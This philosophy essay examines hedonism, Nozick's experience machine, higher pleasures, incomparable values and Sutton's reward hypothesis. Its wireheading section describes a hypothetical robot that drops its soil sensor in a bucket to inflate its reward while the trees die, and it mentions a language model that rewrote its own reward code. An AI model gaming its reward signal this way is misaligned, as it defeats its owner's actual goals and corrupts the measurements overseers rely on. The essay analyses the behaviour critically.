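Carlsmith imagines a physicist called Phoebe, who is working on a theory that may win her a Nobel Prize and spends her evenings with a family she loves. She strongly objects to experience machines. After ten leading psychologists declared her of sound mind, she signed a public statement that nobody may put her in one without her consent, and she has hung a signed copy on her front door.

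Phoebe's neighbour Allan has been reading philosophy and is convinced that only pleasure and pain matter. One night he drugs her, puts her in a machine, and leaves in her place an unconscious android that her family will never be able to tell from her. Phoebe now has more pleasure and less pain, but her simulated family have no minds, and the theories she develops are false even of the simulated world. Wendell, who lives across the street and can see through walls, wants to take an axe to the machine.

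Wendell objects mainly because the decision to enter the machine was Phoebe's and she said no, rather than because her life has got worse. This is an objection from autonomy, and even someone who would happily enter the machine herself can agree with it. Suppose instead that Phoebe loved her machine and had signed a statement refusing to leave it, and that Allan dragged her out because he thought reality was good for her. Wendell would have much the same complaint. So the case provides little evidence about whether contact with reality is valuable.

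A hedonist can say that kidnapping people for their own good nearly always does harm, so our horror at it is useful. Carlsmith doesn't find such answers very satisfying, and his story removes much of the usual harm, since Phoebe is happier and her family never finds out. The hedonist could instead say that only pleasure is good but nobody may force it on someone who refuses it. This view is consistent, but the hedonist must then give up the claim that we ought always to produce as much pleasure as possible, and explain where Phoebe's right to refuse comes from.

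### The pleasure of truth

Perhaps people who refuse the experience machine want a special kind of pleasure. In a blog post, the historian Richard Carrier argues that we get some pleasures, such as that of sex with a real person, only through understanding what is producing them. A hedonist could then say that people who claim to value truth really value the pleasure of living in it.

Carrier is right that some pleasures depend on what we believe. But a false belief produces these pleasures just as well as a true one, and the experience machine can supply false beliefs. Nozick points out that it can even produce the feeling of being connected to reality. If that feeling were all people wanted, they would have no reason to stay outside the machine.

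He also asks what we would wish for our children. Imagine a daughter who grows up to be proud of her paintings, while critics snicker behind her back, her husband has secret affairs, and her apparently loving children detest her. She never finds out. Few parents would call this a wonderful life, however happy she felt. She enjoys feeling loved because she thinks she is loved, and she wants that to be true.

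A hedonist can reply that we find this life unpleasant to think about, and that perhaps we reject it, or the machine, to avoid a few minutes of distress now. Nozick tells his readers to ignore that distress, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy they probably can't, since plenty of people skip the dentist even though going would spare them more pain later. To test this reply, we need a case in which someone wants something she will never experience.

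### A mother's savings

Suppose the dying friend has two young children and wants them to thrive after her death. Two solicitors offer to look after her savings. The honest one will use the money to support the children until they grow up, but because of a mix-up, the friend will spend her last weeks believing it is lost. The other will steal the money, but the friend will die believing her children are safe. Either way, she will forget that she had a choice.

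If she values only the pleasure of believing that her children will thrive, she should choose the thief. Hardly any loving parent would. The hedonist can say that she chooses the honest solicitor because choosing the thief would make her feel terribly guilty for a moment. We can test this reply by first offering her a drug that prevents guilt. If she wanted only to feel better, she would take the drug and then hire the thief. She would surely refuse the drug if she knew that it would lead her to rob her children.

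This is a thought experiment, not data. Many parents buy life insurance, but they also get peace of mind from it, so their behaviour can't settle the question. The thought experiment is still a hard case for psychological hedonism, because the mother's concern gives her a reason to choose the option that offers her no pleasure.

The case is less informative about well-being. Her children will do well only after she is dead, and it is hard to see how that could make her life go better. Derek Parfit described a similar case, in which you meet a stranger with a serious illness and strongly want her to recover. She recovers years later, after you have forgotten her. Your life doesn't seem to have gone any better because your desire was fulfilled.

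The mother's choice is compatible with ethical hedonism if her children's thriving consists in their being happy. She then wants reward states for other people, which ethical hedonists also value. Her choice poses a problem for ethical hedonism only if she would also object to her children living happily in a tank, or among people who secretly despised them.

### When caring pays

Hedonists can also grant that people care about friendship and truth for their own sake, and explain this by saying that such concerns lead to pleasure. Someone who really cares about her friends probably enjoys them more than someone who keeps checking how much fun she is having. Someone who doesn't care whether the ice on a pond is actually thick enough to walk on will eventually fall through.

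According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire not to plug into the experience machine. Rawlette argued in 2009 that we shouldn't treat our judgments about the machine as direct evidence of what is valuable, because we can't tell where those judgments come from. On this view, people refuse the machine out of a good habit that doesn't fit this case. Contact with reality usually leads to pleasure, and people go on wanting it even when it doesn't.

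If that is all Silverstein's argument shows, he concedes that people want more than pleasure and challenges only the inference from what they want to what is good for them. To defend psychological hedonism, he would have to say that people who refuse the machine are still pursuing pleasure. But many of them choose the life they believe will be less pleasant, so he would have to suppose that they have an unconscious desire for pleasure that somehow makes them choose the wrong option.

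The argument is quite plausible as an explanation of why we value reality. But a concern isn't mistaken just because it is useful. People with friends may enjoy life more, and friendship may also be worth having for its own sake.

### Wireheading

Nozick's machine simulates experiences such as writing a novel or making a friend. An agent that could control its own reward signal directly wouldn't need these simulations to get reward, and the signal needn't feel like anything. Controlling the signal this way is called wireheading, after the wires in experiments like Olds and Milner's on rats.

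In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) compares reinforcement learners to hedonistic utilitarians because both try to maximise one thing. She quotes Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, where they write that a learner's "sole objective" is to maximise its total reward in the long run. This picture assumes that the agent can't change how it gets rewarded, just as a chess player can't add a ninth row to the board. But Roff points out that agents may become able to change their rewards as well as their surroundings.

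Suppose a robot waters an orchard and gets a reward of 1 for each litre counted by a sensor in the soil. It can earn 100 a day by watering the trees. Then it discovers it can earn 1,000 a day by dropping the sensor in a bucket. If it does this for thirty days, it earns 30,000 instead of 3,000, and the trees die.

The owner installed the sensor because its count depended on how much water the trees got. With the sensor in the bucket, the count is at its maximum but no longer depends on the trees, so a high count no longer means that the orchard is doing well.

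Whether a robot does this depends on how it chooses between plans. A robot that picks the plan it expects to produce the highest count will use the bucket. A robot that picks the plan it expects to keep the trees healthy will leave the sensor where it is, because it can predict that the trees would otherwise die. The second robot may have learned to care for trees through reward, but it isn't trying to get reward. The language model that rewrote the code for its own reward acted more like the first robot, at least in those few trials.

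People can do something similar, as Brand's leprosy patients did when they switched off the pain that was supposed to protect them.

### Is it a mistake to refuse?

If a surgeon offered you a wire that would keep you in bliss for the rest of your life, while nurses fed and washed you, "this isn't what pleasure is for" would be a poor reason to refuse. Pleasure evolved because it led animals to do things that helped them survive and reproduce, and the wire would cut that connection. But couples who use contraception also enjoy sex without its biological result, and hardly anyone thinks this makes it a mistake. The owner of the orchard can complain about the robot because he wanted healthy trees. Nobody designed you for a purpose, so nobody can make the same complaint about the wire.

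A better reason to refuse is that you care about something the wire would not give you. If a mother turns down the wire because it would make her stop looking after her children, she makes no mistake by the standard of her own aims. If well-being is only pleasure, she is giving up a better life for herself, but people can do that knowingly. She would be confused only if she looked after her children because she wrongly believed it would bring her more pleasure than the wire.

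The surgeon may tell her that everyone who gets the wire is glad afterwards. That is probably true, but the wire makes them glad about everything, so they would be just as glad if they had made a terrible mistake, and their gladness isn't evidence that they chose well. Someone who refuses the wire and is pleased with her decision should be a little careful about trusting that feeling too, because she may just be attached to what she is used to.

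Refusing to plug into an experience machine isn't always wise. Rowland imagines someone who lives alone in constant torment, achieves nothing and has no hope of escape. This person could value reality and still be better off in the machine. In Weijers's survey, people who had felt depressed more often during the past week were more likely to think they should plug in. This result may be due to chance, because he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests. Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that depressed people care less about reality, since they may have more to escape from.

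### Back at the bedside

Suppose someone offers the woman at the bedside a pill. If she takes it, she will go home, believe she stayed, and feel all the relief that staying would have given her, but her friend will spend the night alone. The woman refuses, and it would be odd to tell her she has misunderstood what she wants.

Her reward system may still explain why she cares. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, her desire is the way her reward system responds to the thought of her friend having company. The pill would produce that response without giving her friend company, so it wouldn't give her what she wants.

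A reward theorist can say that the friend's reward states are what matter, and that the pill is a bad idea because the friend would be lonely and frightened. But suppose the friend gets a pill too, and feels someone holding her hand all night in an empty room. Both women are then as comforted as they would have been if the woman had stayed. The reward theorist has to say that nothing is lost, unless the deception leads to further harm. Most people would disagree, because the friend was alone and didn't know it.

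## Can one quantity of reward represent everything people value?

A reward theorist could assign 10 to an evening when the woman really sits with her friend and 4 to an evening when pills make them both believe she does. "Reward" would then mean a number that represents how much someone values an outcome, whatever she values about it, rather than pleasure or any other state of the two women. A single quantity of reward might represent all of people's concerns in this way, even if they care about truth, friendship and great art for their own sake.

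This works only if everything people value fits on one scale. Philosophers have doubted that even about pleasure.

### Higher and lower pleasures

Bentham thought that an activity's value depends only on how much pleasure it gives, so the children's game of push-pin is as valuable as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Mill disagreed. In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* he says that some kinds of pleasure are better than others, and that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". To compare two pleasures, he says, we should ask people who know both. If nearly all of them prefer one even when it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any quantity of the other, it is a higher pleasure. Mill expected them to choose the pleasures of thought, feeling and imagination.

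In 1997 the philosopher Roger Crisp imagined a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. Haydn will live for 77 years. The oyster's only pleasure is very mild, like floating drunk in a warm bath, but its life can last as long as the soul likes. If each of Haydn's years is worth 1,000 and each of the oyster's is worth 1, the oyster's life has the higher total after 77,001 years, but most people would still choose Haydn's.

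The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two relations, both from James Griffin, that could explain this preference. One value *trumps* another if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other. Two values are *discontinuous* if enough of one is better than any amount of the other. Trumping seems too strong here, because a single bar of Haydn isn't better than a lifetime of warm baths. Discontinuity is more plausible, because it requires only that enough music, such as a whole life of it, be better than any number of warm baths.

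A single number can represent this weaker relation. Suppose the oyster's first year is worth 100 and each later year is worth half as much as the one before. The total never reaches 200, so Haydn's 77,000 is always higher. But the oyster enjoys its thousandth year as much as its first, so a hedonist who uses these numbers has to explain why the later year is worth less. If she says music is better than baths for some reason other than how pleasant it is, she has given up the view that only pleasure is good.

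### Treadmills and sandwiches

Rawlette cites Michel Cabanac's finding that people can rate different kinds of pleasure on one scale. In *Pleasure the common currency* (1992), Cabanac argues that we settle conflicts between motives by maximising pleasure.

*Levels of Valence* (Shuman, Sander and Scherer, 2013) describes three experiments by Michel Cabanac. In the first, people walked on a treadmill and rated the discomfort in their chests and in their legs. In a later session they chose the speed for a given slope, or the slope for a given speed, and their choices reflected the sum of their earlier ratings. In the second experiment, the sum of pain and a money reward predicted how long people would hold a painful position. In the third, people rated sandwiches and then chose their lunch, paying for sandwiches they liked or receiving money to eat ones they disliked. They chose the best compromise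 between taste and money.

These results are better evidence for a common scale than ratings alone, because the sums predicted what people did. But the trade-offs were small and familiar. Someone who can weigh sore legs against shortness of breath might be unable to weigh food against a friend's trust.

In *Decision making*, Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac (2007) had people rate how pleasant they found various decisions about political and social problems, then pick decisions from a multiple-choice questionnaire. People mostly picked ones they had rated as pleasant, even when the experimenters asked for the most rational answer. But when the experimenters shuffled the questionnaire, people picked different decisions. If they were using a single scale, its results depended on the order of the questions.

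Shuman and colleagues doubt that one dimension captures everything about how good or bad an experience feels. Someone reading Facebook at work may find it fun, good for her friendships, bad for her work and slightly wrong, all at once. They suggest that people combine these evaluations into an overall one when they have to choose. The combination could be a weighted sum or a series of eliminations. For example, the woman might rule out every plan that leaves her friend alone and then pick the most comfortable of the rest, without ever deciding how much comfort her friend's company is worth.

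Much of the brain research supports the idea of a common scale of value. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, reports that activity in two brain regions rises with the value of goods as different as food, money and moral outcomes, and predicts how people will trade them off. Critics reply that people often decide by rules of thumb, without calculating each option's overall value. Sripada accepts this, but argues that people learn which rule to use by tracking how much value each rule tends to bring. He allows that some kinds of choice may be exceptions.

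Sripada uses "value" to mean whatever plays this part in decisions, and he leaves open how it relates to pleasure. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, finds a "striking variety" of currencies that scientists have proposed, including biological fitness as well as pleasure and pain. So even if the brain has a common currency, it may not be pleasure.

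Heathwood has a different way to put pleasure and pain on one scale. His theory explains both in terms of wanting, so we can compare them by how strong the wants are. This works if the strengths of wants are always comparable.

### When neither option is better

Suppose Mara could become a lawyer or a philosopher. She knows a great deal about both careers, and neither seems better to her. Then the law firm raises its offer by £100 a year. The new offer is clearly better than the old one, but it still doesn't seem better than philosophy. This suggests that the two careers were not equally good, because if they had been, the extra £100 would have made law the better choice.

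This is the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both defended in some form. It concludes that two options can fail to be equally good even though neither is better than the other. Raz calls such options incommensurable, and Chang says they are "on a par". Many writers now call options like Mara's *incomparable* and keep *incommensurable* for values that have no common measure. Andersson and Hsieh (2021), in *Incommensurable Values*, give liberty and equality as an example of such values.

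Mara might not know which career is better. Or there might be no definite answer, as there is no definite answer to whether a man with a few hundred hairs is bald. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate. The argument needs the premise that law isn't better than philosophy, and we can't assert that premise if it is indeterminate whether law is better.

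If Gustafsson is right, Mara's careers needn't be truly incomparable. But a single number for each career would be more precise than her values. If both careers get 50 and the raise is worth 0.1, she ought to choose law as soon as the firm offers the raise, but nothing she cares about supports that choice.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time. Reward is different from reward prediction error.

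Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They begin with preferences, not rewards. An agent's history is the sequence of everything it observes and does, and its goals are its preferences among histories and among gambles on them. Four of their conditions come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

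- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, it likes an apple at least as much as chocolate.
- Independence: if the agent prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
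- Continuity: if the agent ranks an apple above a banana and a banana above chocolate, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good to it as a banana.

An agent that meets these conditions acts as if it gave every history a number, its utility, and maximised the average. We could then define the reward for each event as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. But this reward might depend on everything that had ever happened to the agent. To get a reward that depends only on the latest event, Bowling and colleagues add a condition about time, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Together, the five conditions hold exactly when the agent's utilities fit this formula:

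utility of an event followed by a history = reward for the event + discount × utility of the history

Here the discount can differ from event to event. Suppose dinner has a utility of 10 and a snack has a utility of 4, and the walk to either has a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.9. Walking to dinner is worth 8 (−1 + 0.9 × 10), and walking to the snack is worth 2.6 (−1 + 0.9 × 4). The walk reduces the gap between the meals from 6 to 5.4 (0.9 × 6). The walk's reward doesn't affect the gap because it is the same in both cases. So an earlier event can weaken a preference about what comes next, or remove it if the discount is 0, but cannot reverse it.

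### Values that break the conditions

Incomparable values violate completeness. If Mara's careers are incomparable, she doesn't prefer either one and isn't indifferent between them, but any two numbers we assign to them will imply a preference or indifference. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about happiness and justice, and about a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Anyone who includes these in a reward function has to assume they are comparable.

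Two numbers would represent Mara's values better. Suppose law scores 7 for security and 4 for interest, philosophy scores 4 and 7, and the better-paid law job scores 7.1 and 4. If one option is better than another only when it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one, the raise improves the law job without making it better than philosophy. These scores reflect her values, but they don't determine whether she should choose law or philosophy.

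The hypothesis can hold even when an agent has several aims. For example, Juechems and Summerfield combined hunger and thirst into a single distance from the animal's setpoints. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that the difficulty comes from the form of some aims, such as a minimum that the agent has to meet.

Trying to maximize one quantity while keeping the average of another above a limit can violate the independence axiom. For example, an electric taxi might have to make as many trips as possible without letting its average battery balance go negative.

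| Plan | Average trips | Average battery balance |
|---|---|---|
| Short routes | 2 | 0 |
| Long routes | 4 | −1 |
| Charging all day | 0 | +1 |
| Coin toss: short routes or charging | 1 | +0.5 |
| Coin toss: long routes or charging | 2 | 0 |

The taxi's owner prefers short routes to long ones, because long routes break the rule about the battery. But if a coin toss decides whether the taxi drives its routes or charges all day, she prefers the gamble with long routes, because both gambles satisfy the rule and this one gives more trips. Her preferences are fairly ordinary, but this reversal means that no single reward can represent them.

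A strict version of Mill's view violates continuity. If poetry trumps biscuits, any chance of a poem, even one in a billion, is better than a certain biscuit. With no chance of a poem, the biscuit is better. So there is no probability of getting the poem that makes the gamble and the biscuit equally good. Most lovers of poetry would choose a certain biscuit over a one-in-a-billion chance of a poem, which is another reason to doubt that higher pleasures trump lower ones.

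### Telling two friends about dinner

The condition about time rules out some ordinary aims. Suppose you are arranging a dinner. You will see Priya at lunch and Tom in the afternoon, and you can tell each of them that dinner is on Friday (A) or Saturday (B). You don't mind which day, as long as they both come on the same one. So AA and BB are acceptable, and AB and BA aren't.

Suppose also that you get a reward at each meeting, that the rewards add up, and that the reward for what you tell Tom doesn't depend on what you told Priya. You might try rewards of 6 for telling Priya A and 3 for telling her B, then 4 for telling Tom A and 7 for telling him B.

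| Priya, then Tom | Total reward |
|---|---|
| AA | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| BB | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| AB | 6 + 7 = 13 |
| BA | 3 + 4 = 7 |

AA and BB are equally good, but AB is better than both, and your friends will turn up on different days. Other numbers won't help. AA and BB together use each of the four rewards once, and so do AB and BA, so the two pairs always have the same sum:

AA + BB = AB + BA

If AA and BB are both best, with a total of 10 each, then AB and BA must add up to 20. Neither can be more than 10, so each is exactly 10, and all four plans are equally good. Letting AA and BB differ doesn't help, because if both were better than AB and BA, their sum would be larger than the sum of AB and BA, and the two sums must be equal. Discounting Tom's rewards doesn't help either, since that only replaces his two numbers with smaller ones.

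The problem disappears if you remember what you told Priya. Your reward can then be 0 for whatever you tell her, 1 for naming the same day to Tom, and 0 for naming a different one. AA and BB now each total 1, and AB and BA each total 0. In reinforcement learning terms, the *state* you are in when you meet Tom now includes what you told Priya at lunch.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give the opposite example, in which an agent should act differently in two situations. They also discuss an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the agent knows only where it is, no reward for single moves can represent this task. Such tasks aren't rare. They generated tasks at random for small artificial environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, there were some tasks that no such reward could represent.

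Bowling and colleagues point out that tasks of this kind violate their condition about time. If you told Priya A, you prefer to tell Tom A rather than B, but if you told her B, your preference reverses.

Remembering everything you have said takes a lot of memory, because the number of possible histories grows quickly. If you invite ten friends and say either A or B to each, there are 512 (2⁹) possible histories by the time you meet the last one. You only need to remember whether you have said A to everyone, B to everyone, or a mixture, but you know this only because you already know that you want everyone to come on the same day.

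Memory doesn't help with another of Abel and colleagues' examples, where two ways of behaving differ only in a situation that never arises. They produce the same history, so they get the same reward. Yet people seem to care about such differences. The woman might want to be someone who would stay with a dying friend, even if none of her friends ever needs her to.

### What the numbers stand for

Many things people value meet the five conditions, at least roughly, or would if the state included enough memory. This doesn't show that reward is what makes them valuable, because the numbers come from the preferences. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing apart from the preferences it helps to represent. If we multiplied all of the woman's rewards by ten, they would still represent the same preferences.

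For the same reason, we can't use the theorem to add up different people's rewards. Suppose the woman's evening is worth 10 to her and a stranger's is worth 20 to him. We could double all her numbers without changing what she prefers, and both evenings would then be worth 20. We would need some other way to compare their rewards before we could say that his evening mattered more.

If Sripada is right, some quantity in the brain does help cause our choices, so it can explain why the woman stays at the bedside. But it would explain an addict's search for his drug in the same way.

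Preferences that nobody should have, such as the madman's preference for nuclear war, can meet the conditions too. Knoks and Slavkovik's separate reward functions for morality and self-interest would also need another standard for deciding how much each counts. We can assign 10 to the evening when the woman really holds her friend's hand and 4 to the evening with the pills, but the numbers only record that the real evening is better, and we have to look at the evening itself to learn why.
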